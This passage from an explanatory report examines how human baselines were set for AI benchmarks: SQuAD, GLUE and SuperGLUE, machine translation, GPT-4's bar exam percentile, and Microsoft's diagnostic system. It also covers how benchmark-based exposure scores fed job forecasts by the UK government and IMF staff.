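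SQuAD tests one skill, so researchers also combined several language tests into a single score. The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), released in 2018, has nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing.

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) supplied the human baseline for GLUE. For each task, online workers read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items, and the majority label counted as the human answer. Their average score was 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best system on May 24, 2019. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that by early July, about six weeks later, a new system had passed the human average with a score of 88.4.

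Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative. On a task about duplicate questions from the website Quora, the workers did much worse than the machines, partly because the researchers could not find a simple rule that matched the official labels. The machines had learned the labelling habits from 364,000 examples. When the researchers gave one leading system, BERT, only 500 or 1,000 examples, it did worse than the workers. On a grammar task, linguistics doctoral students had earlier scored 71.3, compared with the workers' 66.4. But the estimate also favoured people in one way, because it used a majority vote of five, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer.

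Wang and colleagues responded with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do. They kept two GLUE tasks on which people still led by about six and eight points, and expected both gaps to be difficult to close. By 2023 the best systems had passed the human score on one and were within 1.4 points of it on the other.

| Benchmark | Human score | Source of the human score | First higher machine score |
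|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | 82.3 | One worker's answer per question | January 2018 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 91.2 | The same answers | September 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 89.5 | Majority of about five workers | March 2019 |
| GLUE | 87.1 | Majority of five briefly trained workers | By July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | Several groups, with different methods | January 2021 |

### Chinese news in English

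Microsoft made a similar claim about translation in March 2018, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Bilingual raters scored single sentences and found no significant difference between translations by Microsoft's system and those by professionals.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with the human versions. When the translators judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they read whole documents, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. Reading a whole document can reveal errors that isolated sentences don't, such as a person's name changing from one sentence to the next.

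Another problem, found by Toral and colleagues, was that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On sentences originally written in Chinese, raters who saw the surrounding text preferred the human translation. Microsoft's result was therefore sound for isolated sentences from this mixture, but it did not establish that the system matched human translators on whole newspaper articles.

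### Why the claims lacked support

By 2023, the best systems beat the human scores on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests (eight tasks and two diagnostic sets). *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* traced how each human score was produced and concluded that claims of superhuman performance were "not adequately grounded".

On most of the tests, people and machines had answered different numbers of questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 items, while the machines answered all 3,245. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. The standard error of the gap is

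√(0.89 × 0.11/100 + 0.924 × 0.076/3245) ≈ 0.032

The lead would have to exceed 6.2 points to be statistically significant, and it was 3.4.

Pay and effort also varied. Workers earned $3.60 an hour on one task and $23.75 on others, and the pay is unknown for the task where people did worst relative to machines. Some official answers were wrong. One passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer was that washing your hair with it is bad. A person who reads the passage correctly loses a point, while a machine can learn from training examples how such questions tend to be labeled.

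Systems could also score well without doing the task. In some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, they did surprisingly well when they saw only the second sentence. The workers who wrote the false statements had often just added a negative word, and the systems had learned to use such words as a cue.

These faults do not show that people were better, as the critique conceded. Small samples can also overstate human performance, and may have done so on the two tasks where people scored perfectly.

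The critique set aside ChatGPT, then new, because it scored below both people and specialised systems. On a task of picking the more likely of two causes or effects, it scored 58.0%, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for people. Unlike the record-holding systems, however, ChatGPT had no special training for these tasks. Later models closed such gaps, and developers moved on to harder tests such as MMLU and GPQA. High scores on SQuAD or SuperGLUE are no longer very informative, because the best models have little room to improve and have probably seen many of the questions in training.

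### Putting the human score on one line

A chart of AI progress has to combine tests with different scales. In *Dynabench*, a 2021 paper, Kiela and colleagues set each test's first machine score to −1 and its human score to 0. The statistics website Our World in Data republished an updated version with the first score at −100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

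SQuAD's F1 scores show how this works. The AI Index's series begins at 67.8 in August 2016, and the online workers scored 91.2. XLNet's 95.1 becomes

100 × (95.1 − 91.2) / (91.2 − 67.8) ≈ 17

XLNet is now 17 points above the human line. If the human score comes from the three practised readers instead, XLNet is exactly on the line, because they also scored 95.1. If both scores stay as they were but the series begins with the 51.0 that Rajpurkar and colleagues' own system scored in 2016, on an almost identical version of the test, XLNet's lead shrinks from 17 points to 10.

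The finished chart omits the online workers, their 24 seconds per question, the kind of text they read and the margin of error. For one of the practised readers, the 95% interval ran from 93.8 to 96.0, which would be more than nine points wide on the chart's scale. XLNet would be below the human line on Amazon reviews.

The 2024 edition of the AI Index uses a simpler method, dividing each score by the human score and setting the human line at 100%. This would put XLNet at 104%, only slightly above the line. The chart's legend describes SQuAD 2.0 as "medium-level reading comprehension", so readers see the name of an ability instead of the name of the test. The written discussion can also misdescribe how people were tested. The 2021 edition said that SQuAD's human readers had answered multiple-choice questions, but they had marked passages in the text.

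The choice of human baseline has a limited effect on forecasting. Replacing the online workers with careful readers would have moved the date when AI passed the human line on SQuAD from September 2018 to 2019, when XLNet appeared. Scores rose steeply whichever baseline is used. A stricter baseline would not have helped anyone decide whether a machine could replace someone who reads for a living, because the chart measures performance on a different task.

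### The charts in government reports

The clearest official use is in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, from May 2024. It reproduced a chart based on data from Kiela and colleagues, with SQuAD and GLUE among the tests, and the caption said that many models had passed the human line by 2024. The report used the chart to illustrate how quickly AI had improved, and the chart is good evidence of that. It is much weaker evidence that the models had overtaken people at the abilities named on it, though the report did warn readers that ImageNet's human score came from a single student.

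The AI Index has influenced policy less directly. The 2019 *Economic Report of the President* referred readers to it, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which publishes the Index, describes policymakers as one of its main audiences. Its 2024 edition summed up the evidence as "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all", and named competition-level mathematics and planning among the exceptions.

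The institute has also warned against relying on the scores. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, said that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but gave incorrect answers when people used it. Yet the article opens with the claim that "AI continues to surpass human performance".

No law, budget or staffing plan is known to be based on the SQuAD, GLUE or translation results. Their documented influence on policy has been through charts and summaries, where they appear as examples of general progress. A ministry planning to replace its translators would need to test the AI system on its own documents and compare the results with the work of the staff who now translate them.

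## Law exams and diagnostic cases

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4, at the time its most capable language model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model passed a simulated bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score "in the top 10% of test takers". This claim compared an AI system with people entering a profession, whereas the human baselines for SQuAD and GLUE came from online workers.

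A later analysis kept the same score but changed the comparison group, which lowered GPT-4 from about the 90th percentile to the 45th. Microsoft has made a similar claim about an AI system that diagnoses difficult illnesses. When the doctors it was compared with had better working conditions, its lead shrank but remained large.

### A score of 298

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states share, takes twelve hours and has two parts, each worth 200 points. One part has 200 multiple-choice questions. The other is written, with six essays and two practical exercises based on supplied documents. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice part and 140 on the written part, a total of 298. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270.

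This was a large improvement. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* found that an earlier OpenAI model scored about 17 points below human test-takers on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI reported a total score of 213 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor.

The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito ran the simulated exam with colleagues and documented how they arrived at the score. The percentile had much weaker support. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles. According to *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024), OpenAI cited no source for its figure, although it described its percentiles in general as conservative. Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI may have calculated the percentile itself.

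The most likely origin of the claim that GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile on the bar exam is a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which based the figure on a chart "generally available online". The figure reached lawyers through stories such as ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, very similar exam.

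### Four comparison groups

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it can change while the score stays the same. Illinois held its bar exam every February and July. Most people who sit the February exam have already failed in July, and in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. On the charts Martínez used, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February chart, while GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th on the July chart.

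Even the July group includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally and score 16 points lower on the multiple-choice half than first-time candidates. To compare GPT-4 with first-timers alone, Martínez had to estimate how their scores were distributed. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and the examiners scale the written half to match, which gives an average total of 287.6. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. On this curve, about 62% of first-timers score below 298 and 31% score below 270, the usual pass mark.

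The last comparison leaves out everyone who failed. GPT-4's percentile among the people who passed is then

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

The study's abstract gives 48% instead, but in its tables that is the figure for a score of 300. GPT-4's estimated percentiles in the four groups were as follows:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
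| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the most accurate comparison is with first-time test takers, or with people who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. Both groups are better choices than the February test takers, who are not typical law graduates. However, people who have just passed are an unusually strong group because they have recently spent months revising, and lawyers who qualified twenty years ago would probably do worse if they retook the exam.

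The figure of 15 for the written half is probably too low. Martínez calculated it by assuming that everyone who scored below 135 on the written half failed the exam, but some of them pass because they do well on the multiple-choice questions. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but argues that the resulting errors on the two halves would balance out. Counting those people as passing would raise GPT-4's written percentile by a few points, still well below the middle of the group.

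GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is large in every group. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers, roughly 60 percentile points below GPT-4.

### How GPT-4's answers were marked

Martínez also checked the score itself by running the multiple-choice questions 50 times with different settings. He got an average of 75.6% right, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had found.

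The written score is less certain. Official graders use a detailed marking guide for each question and first mark the same 30 practice essays to make sure their standards agree. Katz and colleagues, some of whom are lawyers, marked GPT-4's essays themselves and initially knew which answers were the machine's. They reported no marking guide and compared the essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose scores are unknown. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who awarded the same marks or higher. This makes it less likely that the original markers were too generous, deliberately or unconsciously, but the independent lawyers had no official guide or training either.

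A small error in GPT-4's written score would considerably change its rank on that half of the exam. If the true score was nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers to the 24th. GPT-4 had also done poorly on other tests of writing. OpenAI placed it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school-level English literature exam.

Other evidence suggests that the original test understated what GPT-4 could do. When Martínez gave the model sample questions with worked answers, its accuracy on the multiple-choice half rose to 79.5%, which is worth about 164 points instead of 158. When he simply asked it to answer the question, its accuracy fell to 70.9%, or about 150 points. If the written score of 140 was right, the better prompt would have produced a total of 304, which is slightly above the median for people who passed but too low to support the claim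 that GPT-4 beat nine in ten of them. Whether GPT-4 did better than most newly qualified lawyers therefore depends on the prompt as well as the comparison group.

GPT-4's pass is secure, because its score would fall below 270 only if the graders had overmarked the written half by more than 28 points, which Martínez accepts is very unlikely.

### What lawyers and judges heard

Katz and his co-authors rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. They had already acknowledged in their paper that marking essays involves judgement, and argued that any error was unlikely to be large enough to turn the pass into a fail. That argument supports the pass, the paper's main claim, but not the percentile.

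By 2024, Martínez had presented the criticism to practising lawyers on a course run by the New York State Bar Association. Alexander (2024) summarised the course for the association's readers in *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of training smaller models on bar exam questions, cites the lower figures, the 68th and 45th percentiles, alongside the original claim.

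US Chief Justice John Roberts made the most prominent official comment on AI and the law in this period, devoting much of his annual report of December 31, 2023 to the subject. He called AI the "latest technological frontier" and wrote that "any use of AI requires caution and humility" (Fortune, 2024). Days before the report, legal citations invented by AI had turned up in court records in a case involving Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. SCOTUSblog's article on the report mentioned as background that ChatGPT had passed several law school exams, without citing a percentile.

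It is unclear whether any legislature, bar regulator or government paper on AI relied on the 90th-percentile claim. For many official purposes, knowing that the model passed would have been enough. An examining board worried about candidates using AI to cheat, for example, needs to know only that a model can pass. A court or regulator deciding whether people can safely use AI in place of a lawyer needs different evidence, because the exam covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike the work clients hire lawyers to do. A model that does well on the exam may also still invent citations, and a lawyer who files one can lose a case or face punishment.

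GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and current models are far more capable. Neither the 90th percentile nor the 45th describes them.

### Microsoft's 304 cases

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that the AI system MAI-DxO could diagnose up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that this was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

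Unlike the radiology systems described earlier, which read images, MAI-DxO works from text and has to decide what information to seek. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases into interactive exercises. Each begins with a two- or three-sentence description of a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman who comes to hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

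A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as right if the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Doctors who checked samples of its marking mostly agreed with it, and when they disagreed, the model had usually been too strict.

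MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to unnecessary expense, and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 gave a reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of simulated costs. With the panel, a question to the patient about whether he had swallowed any sanitiser led to the correct diagnosis for $795.

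The system scored 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. Most of that came from the underlying model, o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel. The panel mainly saved money. A cheaper configuration scored 79.9% for about $2,400 a case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone.

The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, who got 19.9% of their cases right. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, while the system's headline score covers all 304. This mismatch hardly matters, because one version of the system scored 83.9% on the same 56. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers cannot explain the result.

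All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they would normally have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources, mainly because a search could have turned up the original case and its answer. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant testing doctors without resources they use every day. The doctors spent less than 12 minutes per case on average, although the cases had been difficult enough for a leading journal to publish.

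### Doctors with reference books

Microsoft published a new comparison in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time the system scored 83% on the journal cases, and generalists with reference materials scored 36%. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The study also included doctors working without references, who got 22% of the journal cases right, according to Park (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. The four comparisons, in percent, are as follows:

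| Comparison | System | Doctors | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5 | 19.9 | 65.6 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83 | 22 | 61 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83 | 36 | 47 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80 | 47 | 33 |

The system's lead shrank by 14 points when doctors could use textbooks and web searches, and it shrank further on more ordinary cases. On the emergency cases, the lead was 33 points, which is half the 2025 lead but still very large. If some doctors found the published cases online, references actually helped by less than 14 points, and the comparison slightly overstated the doctors' performance.

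The change of baseline had a much bigger effect on the bar exam claim because GPT-4's score was close to the human average, where scores are bunched together. Among people who passed, the ten points from 290 to 300 span 17 percentile places. MAI-DxO's score was far above the human range. The best of the 21 doctors in 2025 solved 41% of the cases, about half as many as the system, so the system would still have been well ahead of a baseline made up entirely of doctors that good.

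Comparing the AI systems with specialists or hospital teams could narrow the gap much more, but neither study did this. The answer key consists of the diagnoses published with the cases, so by this measure the people who originally worked them out at the treating hospitals were right every time. They often had weeks to do so, help from colleagues in several specialties and access to the actual patient. Nori and colleagues themselves asked whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

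The company's language grew bolder as the measured lead shrank. It referred to a "path" to medical superintelligence in 2025 and to "building" it in 2026. Press reports differed in how clearly they identified the human baseline. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) specified "general physicians" in its opening sentence. Park's headline began with the Korean for "Better than a doctor", and the article mentioned only in its final paragraph that specialists or teams normally handle such cases. Syzov (2026), of the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gave the same caveat immediately after the scores and added that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

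### From simulated cases to patients

None of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint that would clear up by itself, so the 2025 study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious illness in someone who did not have one. This matters in a family doctor's surgery, where a tool geared to rare diseases could send many well people for scans and biopsies. The 2026 emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, but they are still simulations.

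The gatekeeper also makes the work easier than it would be with a real patient. It answers every question promptly and in clinical language, whereas real patients forget, misunderstand or hold things back. The system never has to notice that someone looks grey or winces when they sit down. The text interface also put doctors at a disadvantage, because they normally rely on such signs. The simulation accounts for the price of tests but not for pain, risk or the wait for results.

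Scoring only the final diagnosis can also hide weakness at producing a *differential diagnosis*, the list of illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms. In a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, reported by HealthDay (2026), language models named the final diagnosis very accurately but did less well at producing this list. Doctors depend on it early in a case, when leaving out a dangerous possibility can delay treatment.

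The published scores do not show whether patients would be better off, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide better evidence.

The *Science* results are only six weeks old, and it is unclear whether any health authority has used them or the 2025 figures in its plans. The right human baseline depends on the authority. In a district where the nearest specialist is a day's drive away, the realistic alternative to the system is a generalist with a textbook and an internet connection, so the 2026 comparison is close to the choice officials there would face. A city hospital would need to know how the system compares with its own specialists working together, or how much those specialists improve when they use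 it.

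## Job forecasts built on benchmark progress

Since 2017, economists have used research on AI benchmarks to score hundreds of occupations, and the UK government and staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have published figures based on those scores. The scores rank jobs by how much they overlap with what AI does, but press reports have presented them as counts of jobs under threat.

### A public collection of test results

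In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, began gathering AI test results from research papers, blogs and websites. At the launch, EFF said it wanted to know which types of AI called for legal, political or technical safety work. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) sorted the results by problem, such as recognising images, transcribing speech, answering SQuAD questions and playing Atari video games. They labelled some problems by whether most people, only the best people or nobody could solve them, and called human performance "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with".

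EFF's collection supplied data for the first AI Index, according to Stanford News (2017). EFF has not updated it since 2017, but its list of problems still determines which kinds of AI count in some official job statistics.

### From benchmarks to occupations

The best-known scores come from the business school researchers Manav Raj and Robert Seamans and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, who was deputy US chief technology officer when the White House published its 2016 AI reports. The three combined EFF's collection with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation by 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. O\*NET rates how important each ability is in a job and what level of it the job requires.

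Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018), in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, estimated which jobs AI had affected most between 2010 and 2015. A draft from December 2017, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, shows the calculation. For each type of AI, they used the logarithm of the error rate to turn benchmark results into a rate of progress. They then multiplied that rate by how closely the type of AI related to each ability, using judgements from computer science doctoral students and their own best estimates. Finally, they weighted the abilities by their level and importance in each job and added up the results.

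This method depended heavily on which benchmarks had moved recently, not on whether a system had passed a human baseline, so mistakes in baselines such as ImageNet's 5% did not affect it. Real-time video games had a rate of 0.271 and language modelling, the technique behind chatbots, had 0.013, so games counted about 21 times as much. Seven of the 16 types of AI, including conversation and writing computer programs, got a rate of zero, in most cases because EFF had little or no data on past progress. The method ranked airline pilots as the most affected occupation and telemarketers among the least affected.

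Felten and his colleagues checked the draft scores against the government's plans to update its official job descriptions, on the assumption that AI would have changed the most affected jobs. The correlation was statistically significant but only 0.07, so the scores accounted for about half a percent of the variation. They found no significant link between the scores and changes in employment.

In 2021 they replaced the rates of progress with judgements alone. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, asked online gig workers to rate how closely each of ten AI applications was related to each ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The exposure of job *k* is

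*E*ₖ = Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ × *L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (*L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ)

where *A*ⱼ is the sum of the ten ratings for ability *j*, and *L*ⱼₖ and *I*ⱼₖ are the level and importance of that ability in the job. The division stops jobs from scoring highly just because they need many abilities. Without it, surgeons had the third-highest score, and with it they fell to 387th. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the average occupation has a score of zero.

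The 2021 formula contains no benchmark results. The researchers used benchmark progress only to choose the ten applications, keeping those for which EFF had recorded progress since 2010. The list includes abstract strategy games and recognising instrumental music, but not programming.

### An example with two abilities

This example assumes there are only two AI applications, speech recognition and image recognition, and that jobs require only two abilities. The ratings and weights below are invented. Each weight is the ability's level multiplied by its importance.

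| Ability | Related to speech recognition | Related to image recognition | Weight for a telemarketer | Weight for a surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding speech | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Keeping a steady hand | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Under the 2021 method, understanding speech has an exposure of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and a steady hand has 0.2. The two jobs then score

telemarketer: (1.0 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91

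surgeon: (1.0 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.54

The 2018 method multiplies each rating by the rate of progress, which was 0.081 for speech recognition and 0.230 for image recognition. Understanding speech now has an exposure of about 0.096 and a steady hand has 0.046. There is no division at the end:

telemarketer: 0.096 × 0.8 + 0.046 × 0.1 ≈ 0.081

surgeon: 0.096 × 0.6 + 0.046 × 0.8 ≈ 0.094

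Changing which AI capabilities are counted can move a surgeon above a telemarketer in an exposure ranking, even though the jobs and the technology stay the same. Published rankings have also changed in this way. When *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) counted only language modelling, telemarketers had the highest exposure score of any occupation.

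### Training policy and the IMF's 60%

The UK Department for Education's *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training* (2023) applied the scores to British occupations. It then used education and earnings records for employees aged 23 to 30 to calculate the average exposure of people with each qualification. People who had studied accounting, finance, economics or mathematics tended to be in highly exposed jobs, while those with lower-level qualifications in building and construction were in some of the least exposed. Telephone salespersons came first on the list for language models, and market and street traders came fifth, just below further education teachers. The traders presumably ranked so high because they talk to customers all day and the method does not account for the need to be at the stall in person.

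The department urged caution in interpreting the results, which it said measured relative exposure and did not distinguish jobs that AI would help from jobs it would replace. It also quoted earlier research in the report's introduction that put the share of automatable jobs at 10–30%. ITPro's *AI job risks* presented that range as a finding of the new report and said workers in London and the South East were the most likely to have their jobs "threatened by AI".

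The scores were at least intended for planning, since the report came from a unit responsible for future skills. The government later built on it in a report supporting Skills England, a body set up to address skills gaps. No decision to fund or close a course is known to have been based on the scores.

*Gen-AI*, a 2024 IMF staff paper by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, reported that almost 40% of jobs worldwide, and about 60% in advanced economies, were exposed to AI. It classed an occupation as highly exposed if its exposure score was above the median, so about half of all occupations are highly exposed by definition, however capable AI is. The 60% figure would have been the same if AI had stopped improving in 2021, because it reflects how concentrated workers in advanced economies are in higher-scoring occupations, especially office and professional work.

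The IMF economists added a second index for how likely AI was to help workers rather than replace them. Judges, for example, are highly exposed, but society is unlikely to let software make rulings unsupervised. In advanced economies, 27% of workers had exposed jobs in which AI was more likely to help them, and 33% had exposed jobs in which it was more likely to replace them. The technology site SiliconANGLE (2024) opened its story by saying AI was "set to disrupt 40% of all jobs".

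### Frey and Osborne's 47%

An older and more famous estimate relied on expert judgement rather than benchmark scores. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation (an estimated probability above 70%), perhaps within a decade or two. Machine learning experts had judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, and Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations. They estimated what was technically possible and did not try to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate.

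Three years later, researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated the share at 9%. They started from the same judgements about automation but used a survey of what individual workers did. People with the same job title often do different things, and many have at least some tasks that are hard to automate. The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat jobs, so better measurements of AI would not have shown which was right.

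The December 2016 White House report on automation, which also used ImageNet as an example, quoted both numbers. It also used Frey and Osborne's ratings to estimate that 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4% of those paying more than $40. In the 2023 scores from Felten and his colleagues, however, exposure to language models rises with wages. A government that would direct retraining at cleaners and cashiers based on Frey and Osborne's ratings would think first about lawyers and lecturers if it used the 2023 scores instead.

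### Surveys of AI researchers

Another way to forecast automation is to ask the people who build AI. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 and asked them when specific tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do them within a year. This definition separates what AI can do from what businesses adopt. Many respondents estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

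The descriptions were more demanding than most benchmarks. For speech, the system had to transcribe a variety of accents in a noisy environment as well as a typical person. For translation, it had to match someone fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator, on most kinds of text and in most popular languages. The median dates for a 50% chance compare with later events as follows:

| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
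|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | Roughly on time: a program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | About 2022 | Late: robots were still much slower |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | About 2024 | Hard to date without people tested on the same recordings |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | About 2024 | Probably on time for widely spoken languages |
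| Write a high-grade school history essay | About 2026 | Early: GPT-4 got the top grade in 2023 on a US history exam that includes essays |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | About 25 years early: in 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, and the best student had scored 90 |

The researchers forecast speech and translation fairly well, where progress was already steady. Their least accurate forecast in the table was for mathematics, which they expected to remain difficult for decades. Each researcher answered questions about only a few of the 32 tasks, so each median is based on a few dozen answers at most.

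Their forecasts for work as a whole depended heavily on the question. The median forecast was 45 years for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years when the question was about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. A similar survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023 gave 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, still 69 years apart. It is unclear whether any workforce plan has relied on these surveys, but a planner who did so would have to choose between the two dates.

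### Employment up to 2026

Early comparisons of exposure scores with employment found little connection between them. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2022) adapted the Felten measure to 23 OECD countries and found no clear overall relationship with job growth. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) used the 2021 scores for the United States and did not find widespread job losses in exposed occupations.

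More detailed data show a gap among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) summarises results from the payroll company ADP. The full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, compared with about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

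Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This was mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. These figures use a newer exposure measure, based on GPT-4's ratings of work tasks, but the pattern was similar with the Felten scores.

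Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. In a longer-running sample of companies, they found an 18-point difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The difference fell to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Education might explain that part of the difference, or it might be part of how AI affects jobs, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. A return to normal after the pandemic does not explain the later decline, because the exposed occupations, which had boomed during the pandemic, were already back at about their earlier position relative to other jobs by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

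The ADP payroll sample may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 percentage points in that sample but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error included zero. The ADP sample has relatively few small companies, and some young people may have found work in new businesses that it misses.

Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in Britain and the United States, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The cause is still in dispute. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for working from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied much the same method to the payroll data, exposure still predicted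 a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They think the results differ mainly because the two studies used different data.

The data so far do not show the economy-wide losses that many readers inferred from the 47% and 60% figures. But they are consistent with AI having already made it harder for young people to start certain careers, an effect that is easy to miss in national totals. The American gap widened from 15% to 19% in the latest year, so the absence of widespread losses up to mid-2026 is a poor guide to the next few years.

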